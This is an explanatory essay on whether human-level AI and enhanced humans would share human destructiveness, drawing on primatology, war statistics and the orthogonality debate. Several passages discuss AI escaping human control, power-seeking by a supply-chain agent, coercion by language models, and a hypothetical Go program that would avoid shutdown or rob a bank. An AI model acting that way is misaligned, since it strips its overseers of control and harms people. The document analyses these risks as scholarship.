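# Would human-level AI and enhanced humans be as destructive as we are? The argument from human nature and the evidence

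## What does the argument from human nature claim?

The argument from human nature is that, because humans endanger one another and the living world, artificial intelligence and enhanced humans will pose the same dangers or greater ones. Some writers go further and suspect that intelligence of any kind tends to destroy itself. Some critics reply that aggression comes from evolution rather than intelligence, so a machine need not be aggressive. Others reply that smarter minds cooperate better.

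The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a short version of the argument in CBS News' *Human 'Aggression May Destroy Us All By Nuclear Or Biological War'* (2017). Hawking said that Darwinian evolution fixed aggression in our genes because it helped people survive, and that technology has since advanced so far that the same instinct could destroy everyone. The argument from human nature extends his worry about people as they are to AI that people might build and to people who might enhance their own minds.

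### What the terms cover

Human-level AI means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, instead, and some require it to handle every intellectual task a person can do. The origin of today's leading systems matters a good deal to the argument. They grew out of large language models, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of human writing.

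Transhumanist enhancement is the use of drugs, genes, implants or computation to raise human abilities beyond the present range. Drugs and implants change a person who already exists, while heritable genome editing changes an embryo. Kornienko (2025) explains in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* that a clinic would fertilise an egg outside the body and alter the DNA of the very early embryo, so that every cell of the resulting person carried the change. Kornienko adds that the usual editing tool, CRISPR/Cas9, is not yet safe enough for this and that the practice is banned worldwide. The most radical proposal is whole brain emulation, or "uploading", which would simulate a particular human brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks as that person does. Writers also sort enhancements by their target. Cognitive enhancement aims to improve memory, reasoning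 or general intelligence, while moral bioenhancement uses biological means to strengthen altruism, fairness or self-control.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: the death of every human being, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the long-term future. People might live comfortably after the third. A world war that killed hundreds of millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

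### The premises

Writers usually assert the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Human beings have destructive tendencies: lasting dispositions to cause large-scale harm, whether from malice, rivalry, recklessness or neglect.
2. Minds made from human beings or by them will share these tendencies, or will give them more power.
3. That power will be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.
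4. Nothing reliable will restrain it.

If all four hold, human-level AI and enhanced humans will probably bring about an existential catastrophe.

Premise 1 covers more than cruelty, since a society of kind people that ruined its climate through inattention would satisfy it. Under Premise 2, a new mind might be dangerous either because it resembles us or because it makes us, or some quite different agent, much more effective.

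Premise 3 has some support even without AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that technology has given humanity the capacity to destroy itself for the first time in its history. But several things must happen before a capacity for enormous harm leads to extinction or permanent collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki break a typical route into five steps: a hazardous process has to produce real effects, the effects have to spread widely, attempts to stop them have to fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation has to follow, and survival or recovery has to fail. Each step needs its own evidence, because proving one does not establish the others. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance given the one before, the whole route would have a chance of about 33 per cent. Other routes would add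 to the total, so this does not show that the overall risk is small.

Hawking disagreed with the pessimists about premise 4. He expected people to control the instinct by "logic and reason" and called himself an optimist. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem of restraint as a gap between two quantities, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the relevant capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand. A widening gap does not prove that safeguards are inadequate, because they may have spare capacity, and a steady gap may already be too wide.

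Weak restraint is more dangerous over long periods. In a speech at the Oxford Union in 2016, Hawking said that a small yearly chance of planetary disaster adds up to near certainty over 1,000 or 10,000 years. If the yearly chance is p and never changes, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1 per cent, this is about 63 per cent over 1,000 years and more than 99.99 per cent over 10,000. But if p began at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the chance over all future time would be only about 18 per cent. So premise 4 holds only if restraint keeps failing for a very long time, or fails badly during a short and dangerous period.

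### Inheritance, amplification, universality

People often group three claims under the heading of human nature. Each needs different evidence, and each could be true even if the other two were false.

The inheritance claim is that a new kind of mind will have human destructive tendencies because of how it is made. Enhanced people and brain emulations would inherit these tendencies by default, since both start from a human brain. AI would supposedly inherit them through its training data. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) says that AI learning from human data takes over bias, prejudice and deception along with everything else. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traced harm to "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own.

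A deceptive AI system does not by itself confirm that AI inherits human vices, because the system might have learned independently that deception works. A better test would be to remove the human examples of a vice from the training data. If the vice then disappeared from the model, that would be evidence of inheritance, while it would be evidence against inheritance if the vice survived or was equally common in systems never trained on human data. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, predict that language models will cooperate in ordinary circumstances but, like people, turn to coercion when power is unequal and the stakes are high. On that view, we can learn very little from a model's politeness in everyday conversation.

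AI may also inherit only some human traits. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the drives for self-preservation and dominance come from natural selection, which language models never underwent, but accepts that the models absorb human values from text. If so, a model could pick up our prejudices without having any ambition.

The amplification claim holds that unchanged tendencies become catastrophic when ability grows. Hawking's remark about aggression relies on this claim alone, because it describes an ancient instinct made more dangerous by new weapons. Sornette and colleagues apply the claim to AI, arguing that human societies have always pursued conflicting aims, that slow institutions and long delays kept these conflicts from reaching a crisis, and that AGI would remove the delays. They combine amplification with inheritance, but amplification does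 not depend on inheritance, since a machine with no human traits could still amplify the rivalry between the governments that owned it.

The tendency doesn't have to be a human one either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI system managing a company's supply chain. Gathering resources and keeping options open would help it run the chain efficiently, so a capable system might do both without wanting power the way a person does. Disregard for whatever the goal leaves out is a nuisance in a weak system but could be fatal in a very strong one. Amplification is better supported where harm grows with capability while dispositions stay the same. The case for it weakens if defences grow as fast as the means of attack, or if greater ability changes dispositions, for instance by making agents more patient.

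The universality claim holds that nearly every technological civilisation destroys itself, whatever its biology. It could be true even if humans turned out to be unusually gentle, since we might be an exception or might not have destroyed ourselves yet. Human history, however bloody, is only one case, and our civilisation still exists. The more relevant evidence is general models of competition and technology, and the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Some writers explain this absence by a "Great Filter", a step that almost always stops matter from developing into life that spreads through space. Finding one long-lived alien civilisation would show that destruction is not inevitable, and finding many would refute the claim. The claim would also lose much of its support if we see no aliens because life itself is very rare.

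### Which "human nature" does the argument need?

Many philosophers of biology doubt that human nature exists. Whether this doubt defeats premise 1 of the argument depends on what "human nature" means.

On the oldest reading, human nature is a fixed essence, which Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, defines as a set of properties that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for being human. This view is hard to reconcile with evolutionary biology, because members of a species vary and selection works on that variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* points out that people who lack legs, or the capacity for language, are still biologically human, because descent makes someone a member of the species. The philosopher David Hull raised this objection in 1986 and was left suspicious of all talk about human nature. The biologist Michael Ghiselin went further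 and called human nature "a superstition".

Machery accepts that Hull's objection rules out a human essence, but argues that the concept of human nature survives. Machery defines human nature as the set of properties that people tend to have because of how the species evolved. This definition describes humans in the way a field guide describes the typical robin, without defining what a robin is. Walking on two legs and fearing sudden noises are part of human nature in this sense. The belief that water is wet is not, although nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it and it has no evolutionary history of its own. Traits that are part of human nature can change, and they need not be universal or unique to humans.

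The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds such accounts coherent but questions how much they explain, since the only connection between the common traits on a list is that they occur in the same animals. Such a list also applies only to a particular period. Anatomically modern humans may have existed for some 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread, so what is typical now may not have been typical for most of the species' past.

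Neither complaint undermines the argument from human nature, which requires only a statistical premise about the people who will build and use these technologies. That premise could start from David Hume's eighteenth-century list of common human failings, which includes prejudice, selfishness and a preference for the near over the remote. Someone who agrees with Hull can drop the word "nature" and still accept that such dispositions are widespread and slow to change. Nor do the dispositions have to meet Machery's definition, which excludes traits typical of only one sex. If a disposition to violence were typical of men but not of women, it would not be part of human nature in Machery's sense, but it would still be typical of half the species. Destructive dispositions may not even have to be common, since the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that a handful of malicious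 people could be enough.

The source of a trait determines which new minds could inherit it. A child with an edited genome will inherit a disposition with a genetic basis unless someone edits it out, and an emulation will copy it along with the rest of the brain. A language model can't inherit it in either way, because it has only the written traces of how people behave. Habits that people pick up from their culture are much easier to find in text. Evidence that human aggression is deeply biological would therefore strengthen the inheritance claim for enhanced humans and, if anything, weaken it for AI.

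### Two opposed forecasts

In Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019), Jennifer Zhu Scott, an associate fellow of the London institute, argues that the real threat is a "fatal combination" of self-improving machine intelligence with self-centred human nature, perhaps joined in an augmented brain, an upload or a cyborg. Zhu Scott dismisses the fear of human-like robots as a distraction and thinks it comes from people projecting themselves onto machines. The most advanced systems of the time were plainly unlike us. For example, AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that had beaten top players of the video game StarCraft II, had a style that baffled experts.

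This argument keeps amplification but leaves out inheritance by the machine. The comment offers little support for its premise about human selfishness beyond the size of the incentives, and part of its reasoning is out of date. Zhu Scott expected narrow systems, each good at one task, to prevail commercially in the short to medium term. General models that learn from human writing have since become the leading kind of AI, so whether AI would resemble us, which the comment had treated as settled, is an open question again.

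Ted Chu, a writer on the transhuman future, expects the instincts themselves to disappear. In *How can we Prevent Transhumans’ Violent Behavior Toward Humans?*, Chu (2014) argues that designs that copied human instincts exactly would be unlikely to succeed in a far more complex world, and that robots able to reprogram themselves would recognize this. Killing rivals makes sense for animals that compete for food and mates in the same space. Chu cites Gause's law, the ecological principle that competition is fiercest between species with identical needs, and infers that beings with very different needs would hardly compete with us. Trade and physical distance would further reduce friction.

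Chu's reply is weakest for the transition, because it covers the distant descendants of enhanced people, after selection or redesign has had time to work. The first enhanced people would have almost exactly our needs, which by Gause's law would make them our closest competitors. Chu also concedes that all our close relatives except the great apes vanished as *Homo sapiens* spread. The disappearance of the Neanderthals, the best-studied case, may not have involved much violence. Kornienko reports no substantial evidence that our ancestors massacred them, and they seem to have disappeared because of a changing climate, competition for resources and interbreeding. A successor species could similarly displace us without any murderous instinct.

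In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles T. Rubin observed that compassion and benevolence are human characteristics too, and that the moral limits people place on the law of the jungle are tied to our particular biology. Beings without that biology might not find those limits compelling. If Rubin is right, a mind without human instincts might lack our reasons for restraint as well as our aggression.

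## Are human beings destructive by nature?

Human compassion does not refute premise 1, which is only that people have lasting dispositions to cause large-scale harm. A person or society can have these dispositions and also be compassionate. Biologists have looked for destructive dispositions by comparing humans with other mammals, and statisticians have looked for them by counting wars. These approaches measure different things, since a species could have a low murder rate and still fight a war every century that killed tens of millions.

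### Humans compared with other mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of all mammal species. They added data on some 600 human populations from the Palaeolithic to the present. For each species or population, they calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species. Among humans this included war, homicide, infanticide and execution. The average for mammals was 0.3 per cent. They found no record of such killing in about 60 per cent of the species, though they suspect many cases went unreported.

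Gómez and colleagues then used ancestry alone to estimate the share of human deaths that would be expected to be caused by other humans. Related species tend to kill their own kind at similar rates. Whales, bats and rabbits, for example, rarely do so, while primates do so fairly often. A statistical model can therefore estimate one species' rate from the rates of its relatives. The researchers left out the human figures, fitted the model to the other mammals and used it to predict the human rate. The prediction was 2 per cent of deaths, almost seven times the mammal average. Humans also live in groups and defend territory, two habits associated with more killing in other mammals, but including them only raised the estimate from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent. The model gave 1.8 per cent for the common ancestor of the apes and 2.3 per cent around the origin of the primates, which suggests that the raised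 rate is far older than our species.

Human populations have been both more and less violent than predicted. In prehistoric bands and tribes, the share of deaths caused by violence was close to the prediction. It was higher in most later periods and then fell sharply over the last 500 years. Crowding can't explain the more violent periods, because populations were less dense then than they are now. Chiefdoms, which are ranked societies usually based on kinship, had more lethal violence than the model predicts, and states had less. Recent bands and tribes also exceeded the prediction, possibly because living people can report deaths that leave no mark on a skeleton, or because denser settlement and contact with colonial societies made these groups more violent. Rates varied so much within each period that Gómez and colleagues urge caution about the whole pattern.

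These results support a modest version of premise 1. Humans belong to an unusually violent branch of the mammals, but rates of killing in states have fallen below the level that our ancestry predicts, so ancestry does not set a minimum. The prediction is also rough, because even closely related species can differ greatly in how often they kill, as our two closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, do.

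The 2 per cent figure also combines very different acts. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, object to pooling infanticide with the killing of adults, because the two serve different purposes. They compared five types of aggression across 100 kinds of primate, including humans. Species that killed adults of other groups also tended to kill adults of their own group, as well as infants. Mild aggression, such as chasing, hitting and biting without serious injury, was only weakly linked to killing. Their data on killing were crude, because they recorded only whether observers had ever seen it in a species, so a species with one known case counted the same as a species with fifty.

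Chimpanzees and bonobos show the same gap. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) watched 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the two species. Yet chimpanzees sometimes band together to kill a member of their own group, and nobody has reported bonobos doing this. Zoo groups have no hostile neighbours, so the comparison doesn't cover raids, but it suggests that how often members of a group squabble is a poor guide to whether they kill.

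### Reactive and proactive aggression

The Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham bases his theory of human violence on a similar distinction. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), he separates reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, a planned attack in pursuit of a goal, during which the attacker may be calm. The two types have different triggers and rely on different pathways in the brain, so natural selection could weaken one without weakening the other.

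Wrangham thinks this is what happened to our ancestors. Like bonobos, humans rarely lash out compared with chimpanzees. Hundreds of strangers can share a crowded train without a fight. But we also have a high capacity for planned violence, which we share with chimpanzees and not with bonobos. Wrangham concludes that followers of Thomas Hobbes were partly right to see violence as natural, because we are capable of planning it, and that followers of Jean-Jacques Rousseau were partly right to see people as naturally peaceful, because we seldom lose our tempers.

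In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) proposes how this combination evolved. Our ancestors probably lived in groups under an alpha male who had won his position by fighting his rivals one on one. Once language allowed weaker males to plot together, they could kill him at little risk. The same alliance could then kill anyone with a reputation for bullying or selfishness. Over at least 12,000 generations, aggressive people would have left fewer descendants, and people who shared, conformed and guarded their reputations would have left more. Wrangham calls the result self-domestication, because farm animals also lost much of their reactive aggression. He dates its first signs to about 300,000 years ago.

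On this account, our ability to cooperate developed out of our ability to agree to kill someone. The evidence is indirect. Part of it comes from small-scale societies, where anthropologists have recorded groups putting violent or domineering members to death. Nobody knows how common such executions were in the Pleistocene, and Wrangham concedes that theorists have not formally worked out when subordinates would gain by killing a leader.

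The distinction matters for premise 1 whether or not this history is correct. People can't destroy a civilisation in a fit of temper. Building a nuclear arsenal takes years of work by thousands of people, most of whom bear no particular grudge against anyone, and using it depends on a chain of command whose members do what they have agreed to do. Wrangham observes that proactive killing seems to be more common in war. Temper could still decide how a leader with only minutes to respond reacts to an apparent attack, but planning and cooperation would have put the weapons within reach. Brawls and murders could therefore become less common in a society while it remained just as capable of organising a massacre.

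### The case against an instinct for war

In 1986 an international group of scholars wrote *The Seville Statement* to oppose the belief that biology condemns people to war. They called five claims scientifically incorrect: that we inherited a tendency to make war from animal ancestors, that genes program us for violence, that evolution favoured aggression over other behaviour, that humans have a "violent brain", and that instinct or any single motive causes war. UNESCO adopted the statement in 1989, according to its *What Is the Seville Statement on Violence*.

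One argument is that war varies more than we would expect if it were a fixed instinct. Some cultures have gone for centuries without war, and others have fought often in one period and hardly at all in another. Another argument is that natural selection has not maximized aggression, since breeders who select for it quickly produce hyperaggressive animals. These animals either disrupt their social group or are driven out of it.

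These arguments count against the idea that war is inevitable. Premise 1 is a weaker claim, because a disposition can be real and still depend on circumstances. The statement's claim that violence is "neither in our evolutionary legacy nor in our genes" goes too far. Gómez and colleagues found a clear effect of ancestry on killing, and they note that aggression is highly heritable in mammals, including humans.

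The fifth proposition fits surprisingly well with Wrangham's account. The signatories argue against instinct by describing modern war as an institution that draws on obedience, suggestibility, idealism, language and the calculation of costs. But obedience and idealism are also common human traits, and a government can use them to organise enormous harm. The fifth proposition is therefore compatible with premise 1.

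In *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023), the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson examines the supposed inheritance from apes by reviewing reported killings by chimpanzees. Ferguson argues that chimpanzees kill outsiders mainly where people have disrupted their lives, for instance by feeding them or clearing the forest around them. Ferguson's earlier count covered 18 research sites and a combined 426 years of observation. Of the 27 killings of adults and adolescents from other groups, 15 happened in two conflicts that lasted nine years in total. Michael Wilson, Wrangham and colleagues disagree. In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014), they found more killing where there were more males and denser populations, and no clear link with human disturbance.

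Ferguson also doubts that war is ancient among humans. Mass graves, fortifications and skeletons with weapon points lodged in them become common only in roughly the last 10,000 years, as people settled down, stored food and came under the rule of chiefs. Those who think war is older answer that small nomadic groups leave few remains, and that many of the mobile hunter-gatherers whom anthropologists have studied did fight. The mammal data can't settle the dispute, because a rate of 2 per cent in prehistory could come from raids on neighbours, or from murders and infanticide in groups that never went to war.

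If Ferguson is right, people have no evolved drive to make war, but they have repeatedly made war once they had stored goods to seize and leaders to follow. Nearly everyone now lives in a society with both. Premise 1 would then describe how people behave under those conditions, and changing the conditions would be a more promising remedy than changing people.

### Has violence declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen over thousands of years, and that we may be living in the most peaceful era in our species' history. He estimates that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths in societies without a state, against roughly 3 per cent in the twentieth century, including world wars and genocides. Homicide rates in western Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty after the late Middle Ages. The great powers have not fought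 one another directly since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. Pinker credits strong states, trade, wider sympathies and the spread of reasoning. Others who see a trend towards peace point to democracy, alliances and international organisations.

Pinker does not think human nature has improved. He argues that people still have "inner demons", such as revenge and the urge to dominate, but that institutions have come to favour the "better angels", such as empathy and self-control. So he accepts a version of premise 1. If his history is right, it counts against premise 4, the claim that nothing reliable will restrain us.

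The prehistoric part of the case is the most doubtful. Ferguson objects that the archaeological sites on Pinker's list are unusually bloody and do not represent prehistory. Gómez and colleagues, who used many more populations and weighted them by the number of individuals, estimated a much lower rate of prehistoric lethal violence. They also found the decline that Pinker describes over the last few centuries. If both findings are correct, lethal violence rose after prehistory and then fell, instead of falling continuously.

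Statisticians have concentrated on the long peace. A few gigantic wars account for most of the deaths, so several quiet decades may be weak evidence that war has declined. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 victims. The largest were so extreme that standard methods implied an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist.

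Their solution was to stretch the scale. If L is the smallest death toll in the analysis, H is the world's population and Y is a war's death toll, they replaced Y with

φ(Y) = L − H · log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This barely changes the values for most wars, but as Y approaches H, the new value goes to infinity. Statisticians can therefore apply methods designed for quantities without an upper limit and then convert the answer back. Cirillo and Taleb did this for conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, after scaling each death toll to today's population. The recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, but they estimated the true average at 36.9 million. The estimate is higher because the worst wars are so rare that a historical sample will probably miss some of them.

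Cirillo and Taleb also found that conflicts with at least 5 million victims began 93 years apart on average, so they concluded that some sixty years without one could neither establish nor rule out a decline. If such conflicts arrive at random at that average rate, a given sixty-year period has about a 52 per cent chance of containing none. Scaling past death tolls to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers the chance to about 18 per cent, so sixty years without such a conflict would still be unremarkable.

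The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion about wars between states. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson's proposal that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. If human heights followed a power law with the same average as today, most Americans would be under knee height and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) gives α as about 1.53 for wars with more than roughly 7,000 battle deaths, so about 30 of every 100 wars above a given size in that range will be more than ten times that size.

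Clauset studied 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. To test whether chance alone could produce such a lull, Clauset simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. The simulated wars had no tendency to get smaller over time, yet 62 per cent of the histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet as the real one. About 11 per cent contained a burst of large wars like that of 1914 to 1939.

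Clauset estimates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could distinguish it from chance by conventional statistical standards. If the underlying risk of war has not changed, the probability of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

Clauset's data are compatible with an unchanged risk of war, but they don't show that the risk is unchanged. Clauset rules out only a dramatic shift since 1945 and accepts that a smaller one may have happened. The test also ignores who fought whom and why, and Clauset told Nautilus, a science magazine, that a model with such information might somewhat shorten the time needed to detect a change. The study covers only battle deaths in wars between states, and not murder, civil war or genocide, so it doesn't affect Pinker's evidence on homicide.

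*Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), by Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, challenges Clauset's statistics directly. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not only the largest, and found evidence that wars became less deadly after a turning point, most probably around 1950. Including the smaller wars makes their method more sensitive, but a fall in the size of typical wars may reveal little about the most extreme events, such as an existential catastrophe.

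Pinker and the critics also disagree about whether to divide deaths by population. Pinker does, because the rate shows the danger to an individual. Clauset objects that this assumes a larger population automatically means more war, as if doubling Canada's population would intensify a war in Yemen. For the argument from human nature, the most relevant number is the largest share of humanity that a single conflict has killed. Cirillo and Taleb put it at 19 per cent, for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the second and third centuries. They add that a war involving ancient Rome was very unlikely to spread to the Americas, whereas people now have the technology to kill everyone in the world. This supports the amplification claim even if people have not become more warlike.

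### Dominance hierarchies

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, thinks it is a mistake to blame human nature for our destructiveness. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he surveys the rise and fall of hundreds of states over some 5,000 years. For most of our past, he argues, people lived in mobile and fairly equal groups that could resist or abandon a would-be ruler. That changed where a few people could seize stored food such as grain, monopolise the best weapons, and rule over subjects who had nowhere else to go. Kemp calls the resulting societies Goliaths, meaning sets of dominance hierarchies in which some people control others through violence or the threat of it.

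The curse is that Goliaths weaken themselves. Elites take a growing share of the wealth and compete for status, while corruption spreads and ordinary people lose their reasons to defend the system. A drought, invasion or epidemic can then bring down a Goliath when a more equal society might have survived. Kemp argues that many people were better off after past collapses because they escaped taxes and forced labour. A collapse today would be far more dangerous, because the world is interconnected and has nuclear weapons, and few people could go back to farming or foraging. Kemp blames the main threats on a small number of powerful states and companies rather than on humanity in general.

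This weakens premise 1 less than it seems to. Societies as well as individuals can have destructive tendencies, and Kemp describes a social one that has recurred across continents for thousands of years. Hierarchies also need people who want to dominate, and Kemp accepts that such people exist and that competition for power tends to promote them. But Kemp rejects inferring everyone else's character from the behaviour of rulers. If Kemp is right, distributing power more equally would reduce the danger even if nobody's character changed.

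This is in tension with the mammal study, which found less lethal violence in states than ancestry predicts, but both findings could be true. A state can suppress feuds and murders among its subjects while gathering the means for a much larger disaster, making the average year safer but the worst possible year worse. Kemp's causal claim is harder to test because nearly all large societies on record have been hierarchical, which leaves few large egalitarian ones for comparison.

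### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Optimists take this as evidence that people can control their most destructive impulses when the stakes are high enough. The strength of this evidence depends on how unlikely such a record would be if the danger were serious.

If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of 81 years in a row without one would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent. The 81 years without nuclear war therefore can't rule out a 1 per cent annual risk, which would mean about a 63 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in a century. Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a two-sided nuclear war became conceivable, makes little difference.

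| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 3.6 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a constant risk of 5 per cent a year. It favours a risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by a factor of only about two, so someone who already had good reasons to believe the higher figure should still take it seriously. The real risk has surely varied, and was presumably far higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years. Such close calls may be more informative than the number of years alone.

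A further problem is that nobody would be here to observe a record that ended in extinction. This matters only a little for nuclear war, because most such wars would probably leave survivors. Suppose again that the yearly risk was 1 per cent, and that one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone. Over 81 years, about 44 per cent of possible histories would contain no nuclear war, 50 per cent would contain one with survivors, and 6 per cent would end in extinction. Among the histories with survivors or no war, 47 per cent would be free of nuclear war, close to the 44 per cent among all histories.

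The effect is much stronger for events that always cause extinction. Every observer would find no such event in their past, whether the yearly risk had been one in a million or one in ten. Some philosophers reply that we were more likely to survive if the risk was low, so our survival is evidence that it was low. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and this dispute also affects what we can infer from the absence of aliens. On the more cautious view, we can infer almost nothing about how likely humanity was to destroy itself from the fact that it never has.

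## Does higher intelligence make minds less destructive?

Human-level AI and cognitive enhancement would both add intelligence to the world, so the argument from human nature depends partly on how intelligence affects destructive tendencies. Some writers think reasoning leads a mind to care about a wider range of beings, while others think intelligence only makes a mind better at getting what it already wants.

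### Reasoning and moral concern

The philosopher Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, traces moral progress to the practice of giving reasons. If a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe gathered but objects when anyone takes hers, the others will ask why the cases differ, and "because it benefits me" will persuade none of them. A warrior who claims a larger share because he fights well must allow the same share to anyone who fights equally well, and accept less when his own skill declines. Even a selfish person therefore has to argue in impartial terms, and other people can hold him to them.

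Singer thinks that if people keep pressing this demand for impartiality, it leads them to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Custom can block the process for generations, until someone like Socrates questions the custom itself. Singer admits that a group could consistently adopt the rule that everyone should pursue their own interests regardless of the results, but he sees no reason why a group of rational beings would choose it. He is asking what a group would choose by reasoning together, and he treats what is rational for an individual separately. A mind that needed nobody's agreement would be under much less pressure to argue impartially.

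According to The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms*, Steven Pinker credits five historical forces with reducing violence, including the "escalator of reason", an image he borrowed from Singer. Pinker accepts that people can use reason to plan a war as easily as a peace. He argues that reason favours peace if the reasoners care about their own well-being and live among other reasoners who can affect it. Someone who gives others reasons why it is bad to hurt him has then committed himself to the view that it is bad to hurt them.

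Pinker connects this argument to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. An average teenager of about 2010 would have scored 130 by the standards of 1910. The gains were mostly in abstract reasoning, and Pinker suggests that they produced a "moral Flynn effect", an improvement in moral reasoning, though he says only that the idea is "not crazy". The science writer Michael Shermer is more confident. He argues in *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, published in Reason, that practice in grouping dogs and rabbits together as mammals also helped people see members of other races as fellow humans.

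The evidence for a moral Flynn effect is thin. Two trends in the same century need not have the same cause, and IQ scores were already rising during both world wars. Pinker's examples of past prejudice include Theodore Roosevelt and the young Winston Churchill, who were both intelligent. People born later had more schooling and heard better arguments. Pinker also says that the gains in IQ scores were not in general intelligence, the ability underlying performance on all kinds of mental test. If he is right about the history, it supports education and open debate more than it supports a drug or gene that raised general intelligence.

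### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the opposing view, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that a mind of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

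The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them. He also does not assume that every goal is reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a Tuesday. The man could be a brilliant planner even though this attitude may be irrational.

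The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. It does not imply that most intelligent minds would be hostile, or that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked, as Bostrom points out. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that writers slide from the modest claim that AI will not necessarily be benign to the claim that there is a substantial chance it will be unfriendly, and then to the claim that intelligence and motivation will have almost no relationship. The second and third claims each need further evidence.

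Heylighen rejects this picture as unrealistic. He argues that intelligence in evolved creatures already contains values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to have certain goals, but it does not show that other combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

If goals and intelligence can vary separately, as the modest version holds, even a brilliant mind need not be good. It need not be destructive either, and could be entirely harmless.

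### Could an intelligent mind reject a bad goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The case combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in virtually every cognitive domain, is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and in humans general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them.

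Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a program that plays the board game Go. Existing programs play far better than any human and endanger nobody, because they evaluate only positions on the board. A more dangerous successor would have to work out that it could not win if someone switched it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of those thoughts could not also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second. They admit that they may be wrong, and that a powerful system with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

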